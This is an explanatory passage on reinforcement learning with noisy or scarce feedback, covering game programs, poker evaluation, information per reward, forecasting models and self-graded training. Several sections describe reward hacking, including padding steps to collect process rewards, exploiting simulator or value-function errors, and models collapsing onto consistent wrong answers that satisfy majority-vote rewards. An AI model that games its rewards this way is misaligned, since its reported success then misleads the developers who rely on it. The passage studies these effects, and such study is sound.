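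Tesauro thought that the dice had helped the program learn. They forced it to explore positions it would not have chosen, whereas a program playing itself in a game without chance can get stuck in a narrow set of positions. They also helped games between random players finish, which gave the network a result to learn from. With dice, a small change in a position usually makes only a small difference to the chance of winning, which is easier for a network to learn than the sharp jumps between won and lost positions in chess.

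The game itself may have mattered more than the details of the learning rule. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a competitive backgammon network without Tesauro's rule. They started with a network whose parameters were all zero, had it play slightly altered copies of itself, and moved its parameters toward those of the copies that won.

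**Comparing actions in poker.** Poker has hidden cards as well as the luck of the deal. The leading programs learn it through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes how Brown and Sandholm used this method to train Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, the training program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much each alternative would have earned, which was possible because it had access to all six players' strategies. For each action, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more or less the action would have earned than the current strategy.

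The player then chooses actions with higher regret more often. Under the usual rule, if the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 30, 10 and −5, the player raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter of the time and never folds.

Comparing several actions with the same cards isolates the effect of the decision, which removes much of the luck from the learning signal. A player with excellent cards will make money with almost any reasonable action, so winning money on a hand is weak evidence about how well it was played. GRPO does something similar when it compares rollouts on the same problem, since an easy problem raises the reward of all of them equally.

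In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds of training approaches a Nash equilibrium. No opponent can beat such a strategy on average if the players take turns going first. This guarantee doesn't hold for six players, so Brown and Sandholm had to test Pluribus against people.

No-limit hold'em has too many situations to work out individually, so Pluribus first learned a coarse strategy that treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes. After the first round of betting, it spent between 1 and 33 seconds calculating a finer strategy for the hand in progress. The calculation let every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so that Pluribus would not settle on a strategy that an opponent could easily exploit. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes an earlier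 two-player program, Libratus, that also combined a precomputed strategy with calculation during play.

Computing the coarse strategy for Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Simulated hands are so cheap that a program can play enough of them to average out the luck. Matches against people are much more expensive, and for a long time they were too short to show who was better.

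### Proving that a poker program is better

In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2016) that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In their simulations, a single hand's result had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, luck would shift the average over 80,000 hands by about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, about half of Claudico's losing margin.

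Libratus settled the question for the two-player game in 2017 by beating four top specialists over 120,000 hands in 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about four standard errors by the same estimate.

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT to get the same certainty from fewer hands. It estimates how lucky each event was and subtracts the luck from the result. Suppose that a player has bet everything on a pot of 100 chips and will win it with probability 0.8, depending on the last card. The position is worth 80 chips, but the result will be 100 or 0. To correct for the card, the evaluator needs a formula that values the position after each possible card. Even a poor formula will do, such as one that puts the position at 90 after a winning card and 20 after a losing one:

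- average value before the card: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76
- correction after a winning card: 76 − 90 = −14, so the result counts as 86
- correction after a losing card: 76 − 20 = +56, so the result counts as 56

The corrected results still average 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 56 = 80, but their standard deviation is 12 instead of 40. The corrections average zero whatever values the formula gives, because the evaluator knows the true probability of each card. A less accurate formula therefore removes less of the luck but does not favor either player.

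AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, because the evaluator knows how likely the program was to make each one. It averages over all the private cards the program might have held while playing the hand the same way, since the opponents couldn't see the cards and would have acted the same. In simulated two-player hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so the same certainty took about a tenth as many hands. Edelkamp proposes a simpler correction for skat ratings, which gives players more credit for winning with a hand that usually loses.

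Pluribus's reported win depended on this correction. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) points out that Pluribus lost money in that test. After the AIVAT correction, Brown and Sandholm estimated that it had won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. That is a very high win rate against professionals, but the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. A second test, in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, gave a similar result of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

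Kim and Sandholm also show how the correction can go wrong. The proof that it favors no player assumes that the evaluator chose the value formula before seeing the results. When they fitted a formula to the Pluribus hands to make the results vary as little as possible, all the players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting other formulas, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct. With a proper formula, giving less weight to hands where its values are uncertain reduced the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, at the risk of a small bias.

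### What a narrow spread implies

The success of these programs shows that luck in a game does not necessarily make AI weak at it. When ratings are narrowly spread, the better of the rated players win only slightly more often than the others, so a single result is poor evidence of skill, and anyone learning from results alone needs a great many of them. The spread does not determine how well a new kind of player could do.

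Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, argue that luck is always relative to a group of players. They measure it by how much uncertainty about the result remains once you know who is playing. If half the players win 55% of their games against random opponents and the other half win 45%, knowing which half a player belongs to removes only 0.7% of the uncertainty about a result, so the game is 99.3% luck by this measure. The same game could have less luck among players who differ more. Similarly, Duersch and colleagues point out that chess would look like a game of pure chance if all the players were equally good.

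Two games with the same spread of ratings can therefore have very different skill ceilings, meaning the largest advantage that any player could have. Suppose the ratings in both games have a standard deviation of 30 points. In one, coin tosses decide three quarters of the matches, so even a perfect newcomer can't score more than 62.5%. The other has no coin tosses, but all its players learned from the same mediocre book. A newcomer with a better method might win nearly every match there, and no one could have predicted this from the old ratings. Calculating the 89-point limit in the first game requires knowing the share of matches decided by coin tosses, which can't be worked out from the ratings alone.

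Poker seems to lie between these extremes. It involves a lot of luck that no player can remove, but Libratus still had a large advantage over specialists who were among the best in the world. Gilbert and Wells list poker alongside chess as a game whose limit of skill is still unknown.

The highest achievable win rate also depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is a Nash equilibrium and wins half of the decided games on average, even against someone who always plays rock. A player who notices the habit can win every time by playing paper. Pluribus did not try to exploit its opponents' habits, so its win rate is not an upper limit on what a player could earn against them.

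The gap in the argument about games also appears in arguments that politics or persuasion leaves little room for superhuman skill because the best people are not far ahead of the rest. A stronger reason for doubt is that these fields have no simulator. TD-Gammon, Libratus and Pluribus could generate as much experience as they needed, and the rules made each simulated result as good as a real one. By contrast, Tesauro noted in 1995 that a program for financial trading might have only a fixed amount of historical data. A forecaster with an edge as small as the one in fast hold'em would need about 16,000 independent results to confirm it, or about 300 years at one forecast a week.

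## Late and scarce feedback

Luck makes each result a poor guide to skill. Many tasks also produce very few results, and an agent learns little from rare feedback even if it is always correct. A programming agent can work for hours and write a million tokens before a test passes or fails, and a company's founders may wait years to learn whether their plan was sound.

### How much a verdict can teach

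Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expected answer carries less information and a surprising one more: a result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Averaged over success and failure, the pass-or-fail reward for one episode (an older word for a rollout) carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

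bits, where p is the model's success rate.

| Success rate | Bits in a verdict, on average | Bits in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

At a success rate of 1%, each success provides 6.6 bits of information and each failure only 0.014 bits. Training on a hard task therefore consists of long stretches with almost no information and an occasional success that provides much more.

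The last column applies when the model is given the right answer, as in pretraining, where it predicts the next token of a text and then gets the actual token. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the more it learns. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued that reinforcement learning gets much less information per sample than this, and he revisits the argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The difference matters most at low success rates, where a model may spend most of its training. If every tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same computing power, a model that improves from one success in 100,000 to one in two uses nearly two thirds of its computing power below a 1% success rate, where a verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit.

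The two formulas are not quite comparable. At a 90% success rate they give 0.47 bits for the verdict and 0.15 for the answer, but the answer should carry at least as much information, because anyone who knows it can work out the verdict. The mismatch arises because only the first formula counts the information from occasional failures. It doesn't affect the conclusion for hard tasks.

Reinforcement learning also provides far less information per token than pretraining. Toby Ord compares the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, and Ord puts the useful amount at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem gets at most one bit from the reward, or 0.0001 bits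 per token. On long programming tasks, which may take a million tokens, it gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token, though Ord's summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The estimate of 3 bits per token is probably too high. Ord checks it by dividing the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens it trained on, which gives about 3 bits per token. Patel does the same for Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion 16-bit parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets 0.075. That model therefore cannot have stored anywhere near 3 bits per token. Using 0.075 reduces pretraining's lead to a factor of about 750 for the mathematics problem and 75,000 for the programming task, which is still very large.

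Ord himself objects that the figures are ceilings, and a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score. He also notes that some bits are more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, far more than the exact wording of a hasty web comment does. Patel now thinks that learning fewer bits may even be an advantage, because training changes only what affects success and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

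Ord expects the shortage of information to limit how many tasks a model can do more than how well it does each one. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Ord predicts that models trained with more reinforcement learning will excel at the tasks their developers choose and show fewer unplanned abilities.

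### One reward for a thousand decisions

A single final reward also doesn't show which decisions led to it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

Consider a task with T independent decisions, each of which is equally likely to add one point to the final reward or take one away. To find out whether a certain choice helps, the training program can compare the rewards of episodes with and without it. The choice always has the same effect, but the other T − 1 decisions add noise with a variance of T − 1. For the effect to equal two standard errors, the program needs

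n = 4(T − 1)

episodes. That is 36 episodes for ten decisions, about 400 for a hundred and about 4,000 for a thousand. The episodes are longer too, so the total number of decisions the model has to make grows with the square of the length, from 360 to about 4 million.

GRPO has the same weakness because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Longer tasks need more rollouts to average out the effects of luck and mistakes in other decisions.

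In many tasks, unlike this example, one bad step ruins the whole attempt. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 690-step task only 0.1% of the time. A verdict on the longer task provides about 0.01 bits of information on average. When an attempt fails because of one mistake, training also discourages the 689 steps that were right.

### Denser feedback and its errors

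Developers can try to supply feedback before an attempt ends. One way is to use a value function, a network that predicts the final reward partway through the attempt, as TD-Gammon and PPO do. If the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.62 after one step and falls to 0.15 after the next, the second step was probably the mistake, and the training program can give it an advantage of −0.47.

The harm a poor estimate does depends on how it is used. A program can subtract the estimate made before a step from the actual final reward. A wrong estimate then makes the updates noisier but still right on average, for the same reason that AIVAT's poker corrections favor no player. But this subtraction removes only the luck that came before the step. To remove later luck, or to avoid waiting for the result, the program has to replace the final reward with an estimate made after the step, and errors in that estimate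 become errors in the reward. For example, if a value function overrates negotiations in which the parties agree on something early, the model will learn to make early concessions.

Process rewards give credit for individual steps, such as each valid line of a proof or each sensible action in a search. A person or program must therefore judge unfinished work, which is often harder than checking a result. If each plausible step earns a point, a model can collect more points by adding unnecessary steps. These steps earn nothing if each reward is instead the amount by which a step raises the estimated value, because the rewards then add up to the final estimate minus the first one. *FutureWorld* (2026), which describes a training system for forecasting, objects that process rewards based on a rubric (a list of grading criteria) tie the training signal less directly to the real goal. A model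 can satisfy every criterion for good research and still make bad forecasts.

Shorter subtasks give feedback sooner and make it clearer what caused a success or failure. But a model may already be good at the short tasks, and a pass or fail result carries as little information at a 99% success rate as at 1%. Skill on the parts also may not add up to skill on the whole. Ten software modules can each pass their tests and still not work together. Patel sees a hint of this problem in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts can get worse when users give them long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

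Patel is more hopeful about self-distillation, which needs no outside evaluation. A model that has worked on a project for a week has a long record of it in its context, which a fresh copy lacks. Self-distillation trains the fresh copy to match the experienced copy's predictions token by token. Each token provides a signal, but the fresh copy learns the experienced copy's mistakes along with its correct conclusions. The signal also loses its value once the fresh copy makes an error, because the rest of its output continues an attempt that the experienced copy would never have made. One proposed fix is to have the experienced copy rewrite the attempt from the error onward.

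### The Matthew effect

Scarce feedback slows learning more on some problems than on others. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning and tracked its results on 30 competition questions from AIME 2025. The "hard" questions were those that the model failed in all 32 attempts before this training. He divided the others evenly into "medium" questions, which it solved 3.8% of the time on average, and "easy" ones, which it solved 22.7% of the time. The average score rose during training, but most of the improvement came from the easy questions, and the model still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts at the end. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have will receive more.

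One cause is the factor p(1 − p) in the learning equation, which is largest when the model solves a problem half the time. The gains Yang measured followed this pattern and were largest on problems that the starting model had solved one to six times in eight. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. With sampling, the untrained model solved them 23.5% of the time and solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

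*Closing the Loop* (2026) may show that learning also stalls when a model succeeds too often. Training raised a model's score on grade-school mathematics by 12 points when about 30% of its rollouts succeeded, but brought no measurable gain on harder mathematics when about 77% did. The two runs used different tasks and different versions of the model. The average success rate also can't explain the contrast by itself, since the variance of a pass/fail reward, p(1 − p), is 0.21 for the first run and 0.18 for the second. A high success rate could explain it only if the 77% came mostly from problems that the model solved every time, which would leave many groups of rollouts with no differences in reward to learn from.

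Measurement may exaggerate the effect. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of success by 20 on every question. Success rates of 22.7% and 3.8% then rise to 85% and 44%, while a rate of 0.01% rises only to 0.2%. In 32 attempts, the model would still have a 94% chance of failing the hardest question every time. A chart like Noukhovitch's would then show no progress on that question, although the odds of success had risen 20-fold there too. And because the 30 questions were a test set, a lack of reward on them can't have held the model back. It must have failed to learn the necessary skills from the training problems.

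Direct evidence of a threshold comes from very small models. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters in a puzzle world where the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded at least once. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. If the same number held for a language model trained with groups of eight attempts, the model would need about 450 groups at a success rate of 1% and about 4,400 at 0.1%. These figures are only illustrations, because the threshold changed with the learning rate and model size.

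Such learning looks sudden. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that earn zero reward for many steps until the model abruptly solves them. Until then, the rewards don't show which problems are close to being solved. The paper's method ranks the failed attempts and gives some more credit than others, which led to earlier first successes and higher pass@k. The ranking is a kind of process reward, so it can also favor the wrong failures.

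Adding easier problems to training can help or hinder a model in learning hard ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that a model with no success on a hard task learned it once the researchers mixed in easier versions. Yet *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model keeps sharpening its answers to easy problems and stops learning from hard ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on easy problems likewise narrowed the range of problems that a 3-billion-parameter model could solve. Training on hard problems widened that range but made the model forget some of the easy ones. These hard problems were all learnable, because the researchers had left out any that the model never learned to solve. A possible explanation for these findings is that easier problems help only when they teach the model something it lacks.

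More correct rollouts are not always enough for a model to learn a hard problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that a substantial share of hard problems stayed unlearned even though correct rollouts appeared during training, and that existing sampling and optimization methods didn't fix this.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective. Given many attempts, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version solved, plus three that neither did. Three problems are a small sample, but they suggest that some of the Matthew effect comes from GRPO itself rather than from pass-or-fail rewards in general.

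### Delay in steps and delay in time

A game of Go may take 200 moves to produce a result, which makes credit assignment harder, but a computer can play a game in seconds and then play another. A drug trial may involve only one decision, the choice of dose, but take five years. Faster computers don't shorten that delay, so it limits how many results exist.

If an outcome takes a year to observe, a training run with 500 updates, each based on the results of the one before, takes 500 years. A developer could start thousands of attempts at once, but would get only one update after a year, for a model that was probably obsolete by then. Many such attempts would also interfere with each other. If a thousand copies of a model each launched the same product in the same market, the results wouldn't show how any one launch would have done alone.

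Patel argues that being "grindable" matters as much as being verifiable. In a grindable domain, many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel from exactly the same starting point. Programming is grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. His main example of a domain that isn't grindable is computer use, such as ordering goods from a website. Checking whether the order went through is easy, yet progress has been slower than in programming. He suggests this is partly because a shop like Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Developers have to build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of labor.

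He expects this obstacle to disappear soon, because models that program well can build the imitations. He sees no similar solution for starting a business, winning court cases or running an election campaign. GRPO needs a group of rollouts that start from the same situation, and nobody can restart an election campaign to try a different speech.

Patel also considers replies to this argument. AI companies are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will produce a general problem-solving skill that a model could apply to a business or a campaign. He calls this an open empirical question. Another reply is that models can learn from their context during a task, without changing their parameters. If an employee takes six months to become useful, six months of records might fit into a large enough context. But the model would lose what it had learned when the job ended, unless training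 transferred it to the parameters.

Companies could also train on the experience of their users. Cursor, a programming tool, continually updates the model that suggests edits, using more than 400 million requests a day. This works because users accept or reject an edit immediately and the task is the same for everyone. Feedback about how a particular organization works is much scarcer.

Simulation is the most speculative response to late and scarce feedback. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, would probably beat a human novice after both had played for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. A model might rehearse a negotiation in the same way. But the simulator would then be the verifier, and the model could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. A courtroom is also much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

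### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting avoids part of this problem. A forecast of an election doesn't change who wins, so a model can make a thousand forecasts of an election that is already over, and a program can grade them all. This works only if the model doesn't know the result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model sees only material from before a cutoff date and a separate program that knows the outcome assigns the reward at the end.

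The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On average, a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability, but a single outcome is very weak evidence of what that probability was.

Suppose that the true chance is 75%, and compare a forecast of 75% with one of 70%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.0625 and 0.09, so the better forecast leads by 0.0275. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.5625 and 0.49, and the better forecast trails by 0.0725. Then

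- average lead: 0.75 × 0.0275 − 0.25 × 0.0725 = 0.0025
- standard deviation of the lead: (0.0275 + 0.0725) × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.0433
- questions needed for two standard errors: (2 × 0.0433 / 0.0025)² = 1,200

The outcome of such a question carries 0.81 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. But only about 0.009 of those bits help distinguish a probability of 70% from one of 75%, and the rest reflect the randomness of the event.

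The number of questions needed to detect an error is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an error of ten points takes 300 questions and an error of one point takes 30,000. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and many aren't. Fifty questions about the same election may all depend on one late swing in the vote.

Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't reduce the noise from chance outcomes, because every rollout on a question is scored against the same outcome. If an event with a 25% chance happens, training favors rollouts that predicted 40% over those that predicted 25%. Such errors cancel only across questions, and a model that trains on the same question many times can memorize its outcome.

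The first large experiments still brought clear gains. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. According to *FutureWorld*, the training set had about 110,000 resolved events. On 1,265 test questions, no single model had a better Brier score than the market. In a simulation, bets based on the models' forecasts still returned about 10%, because forecasts that are worse overall can reflect information the market has missed. But when market prices implied near certainty, the best model did no better than chance at betting against them.

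That model worked from information collected in advance, so training couldn't improve its research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web itself, with filters to keep out anything published after each question's cutoff date. They trained it with GRPO in a single pass through more than 2,100 resolved questions. On 265 questions it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The cost saving is more reliable than the difference in scores. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, chance would shift the gap between their scores by about 0.005 or 0.006, well over the observed 0.002.

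When a model trains on questions that have already been resolved, the answers may leak through the filters. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids this risk by training on questions whose outcomes were not yet known at the time. This left only 680 questions for reinforcement learning. The researchers also had a language model write questions that would resolve within three to seven days. This keeps the wait for outcomes short, but a model trained on next week's events may not learn what matters for events five years away.

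By late 2026, AI forecasters were about as good as skilled people. The forecasting platform Metaculus holds regular tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals:

| Tournament | Bot team's score relative to professionals |
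|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time, so the tournament can't show which team is better. Individually, people still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

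Other evidence supports this. A year after writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish AI agents from skilled humans on its benchmark. In August, a bot led a Metaculus tournament open to both bots and humans. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays bolder claims from company founders, one of whom said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

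This progress may not come mostly from outcome rewards. Alexander describes a typical AI forecaster as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. If general models improved at forecasting mainly through training on other things, slow feedback is less of a barrier than Patel suggests, and Ord's worry about breadth also looks weaker. It is also easier to show that AI forecasters match people than to show that they are a few points better, because detecting such a small difference takes hundreds or thousands of independent questions. Seasonal tournaments can supply that many only for events that resolve within months, and ten-year forecasts made today won't produce their first results until 2036.

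## Self-play and self-grading without an outside check

A model that could produce its own feedback would not have to wait for results from the world. This approach can work well in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest earlier programs at all three.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide a search through hundreds of possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training then minimizes

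(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The first term improves the network's judgment of positions. The second moves its first guess toward the outcome of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

Self-play works in competitive two-player games because the rules, not the network, determine every result, and because an equally strong opponent keeps each side's score near half. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two copies can't both earn more by agreeing on something false.

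A language model that writes its own tasks can keep them at the right difficulty by discarding those it always or never solves. If the tasks are about code, a computer can run the code to check the answers independently of the model. But most subjects have no rules that a program can apply. When the model grades its own answers, the grades reflect only what it already believes, and no opponent loses when it accepts a false answer.

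### Majority vote, confidence and entropy

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into those that measure agreement among several attempts and those that measure confidence within a single attempt.

The usual agreement reward is a majority vote. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program counts the final answers, and each attempt with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. If five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, GRPO assigns the five an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29, whether or not 12 is right.

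The simplest confidence reward is the probability that the model assigned to its own response, which is the product of the response's token probabilities. This product shrinks as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token response has a probability of 0.005. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on this reward drifted toward overly short answers.

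Averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens removes the advantage of short responses but rewards repetition. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model adds 90 repetitive tokens that it predicts with probability 0.99, the average rises to −0.08, although the answer is no better.

An entropy reward uses the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position. With two options, the entropy −Σ p log p is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is the negative of the average entropy, so it also favors predictable text. Both averages led to repetitive padding in the experiments. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform, were more robust.

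### A right majority and a wrong one

He and colleagues also derive what majority voting does to the model's answers under a KL penalty with weight β. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training ran to completion against one fixed vote, p would become

pm / (pm + 1 − p), where m = e^(1/β)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by m. A real training step moves the odds in the same direction, but by less.

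Suppose m is 2 and the model trains on two problems. It solves problem A 60% of the time. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 20%. With enough rollouts, the vote will pick the right answer on A and the most common wrong answer on B.

| Rounds of training | A: right answer | B: wrong majority answer | B: right answer | Average reward | Average accuracy |
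|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% | 71% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% | 83% | 49% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% | 91% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 2% | 97% | 49.9% |

On problem B, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts 71% of the wrong ones, so J starts at −0.71. It then falls toward −1 as the other wrong answers disappear.

The average reward approaches 100%, but accuracy stops at 50%, which is how often the first majority vote was right. The starting model could have reached the same accuracy without training by voting on each problem. Training makes a single attempt as accurate as the vote, so the model uses less compute per problem. It also removes right answers that were in the minority. The model's chance of solving problem B at least once in eight attempts falls from 94% before training to 0.5% after ten rounds.

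He et al. prove that p goes to 1 if the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result and calls the outcome reward hacking when the top answer is wrong.

### Early gains, then collapse

Majority voting can work very well at first. He et al. used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers tried five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

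The collapse can be sudden and complete. The model may end up giving the same final answer to almost every problem, which makes all its attempts agree and earns the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that still wrote mostly orderly reasoning but put a wrong, consistent answer in the answer box. Its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed. Collapse under confidence and entropy rewards lowered scores on those tasks too, probably because these rewards act on every token, not just the final answer.

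The two-problem calculation can't produce a collapse like this. If the first majority votes never changed, the model's accuracy would level off near the accuracy of those votes. But when He and colleagues trained seven models with settings that speed up collapse, the share of rewards that matched the true verdict fell below 1% within 14 to 195 steps, so votes that had been right must have become wrong.

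A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on some problems can at first make the votes on others more accurate. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that after a model started with a small share of labeled problems, its own labels became more accurate over three rounds. But with thousands of problems, the easiest way to make attempts agree is a habit that works on all of them, such as always giving the same answer. Nothing in the training set counts against this habit, just as nothing counted against the shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues.

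He and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the model's confidence tracks correctness. To test this, they trained the small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. One right answer became wrong, and two wrong answers became right because the most confident rollouts were usually correct even though the model's default answer wasn't.

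The starting model matters for the same reason. Majority-vote rewards stayed over 80% accurate throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. For a base model of the same size, their accuracy was close to zero by step 200. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. This test requires an answer key because they define collapse by comparing the rewards with true answers, although they say it needs none.

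### When the gains are safe

In the same study, He and colleagues found that small training sets prevent collapse. They trained the model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Each step used 32 problems, so the model saw every problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. With 32 problems, the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, and it largely stops changing. With a large set, it keeps encountering problems on which its answers differ between attempts.

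This makes majority voting suitable for test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the questions it has to answer, without knowing the answers. Training on 40 competition problems raised the model's score on those problems and on a different competition, without a collapse.

The model improved on other problems even after training on 32 problems that the researchers had chosen because the majority answer was wrong. It can't have learned correct answers from these votes. As with the coin-flip rewards of Shao and colleagues, the gain may come from strengthening habits this Qwen model already had.

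Several measures can delay collapse on larger sets. A developer can train only on the easiest third of the problems, identified solely by how often the model's own answers to each one agree. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model also keeps training more stable, because the model being trained can no longer change the verdicts by changing its answers. A small set of labeled problems, perhaps 1% of the training set, can show when accuracy has peaked, though those labels are outside information.

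### One copy sets the tasks and another solves them

In proposer-solver training, the model also writes the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, compare their version to AlphaZero. A single model plays both roles, and Python acts as the outside check. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. This provides three kinds of task:

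- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs

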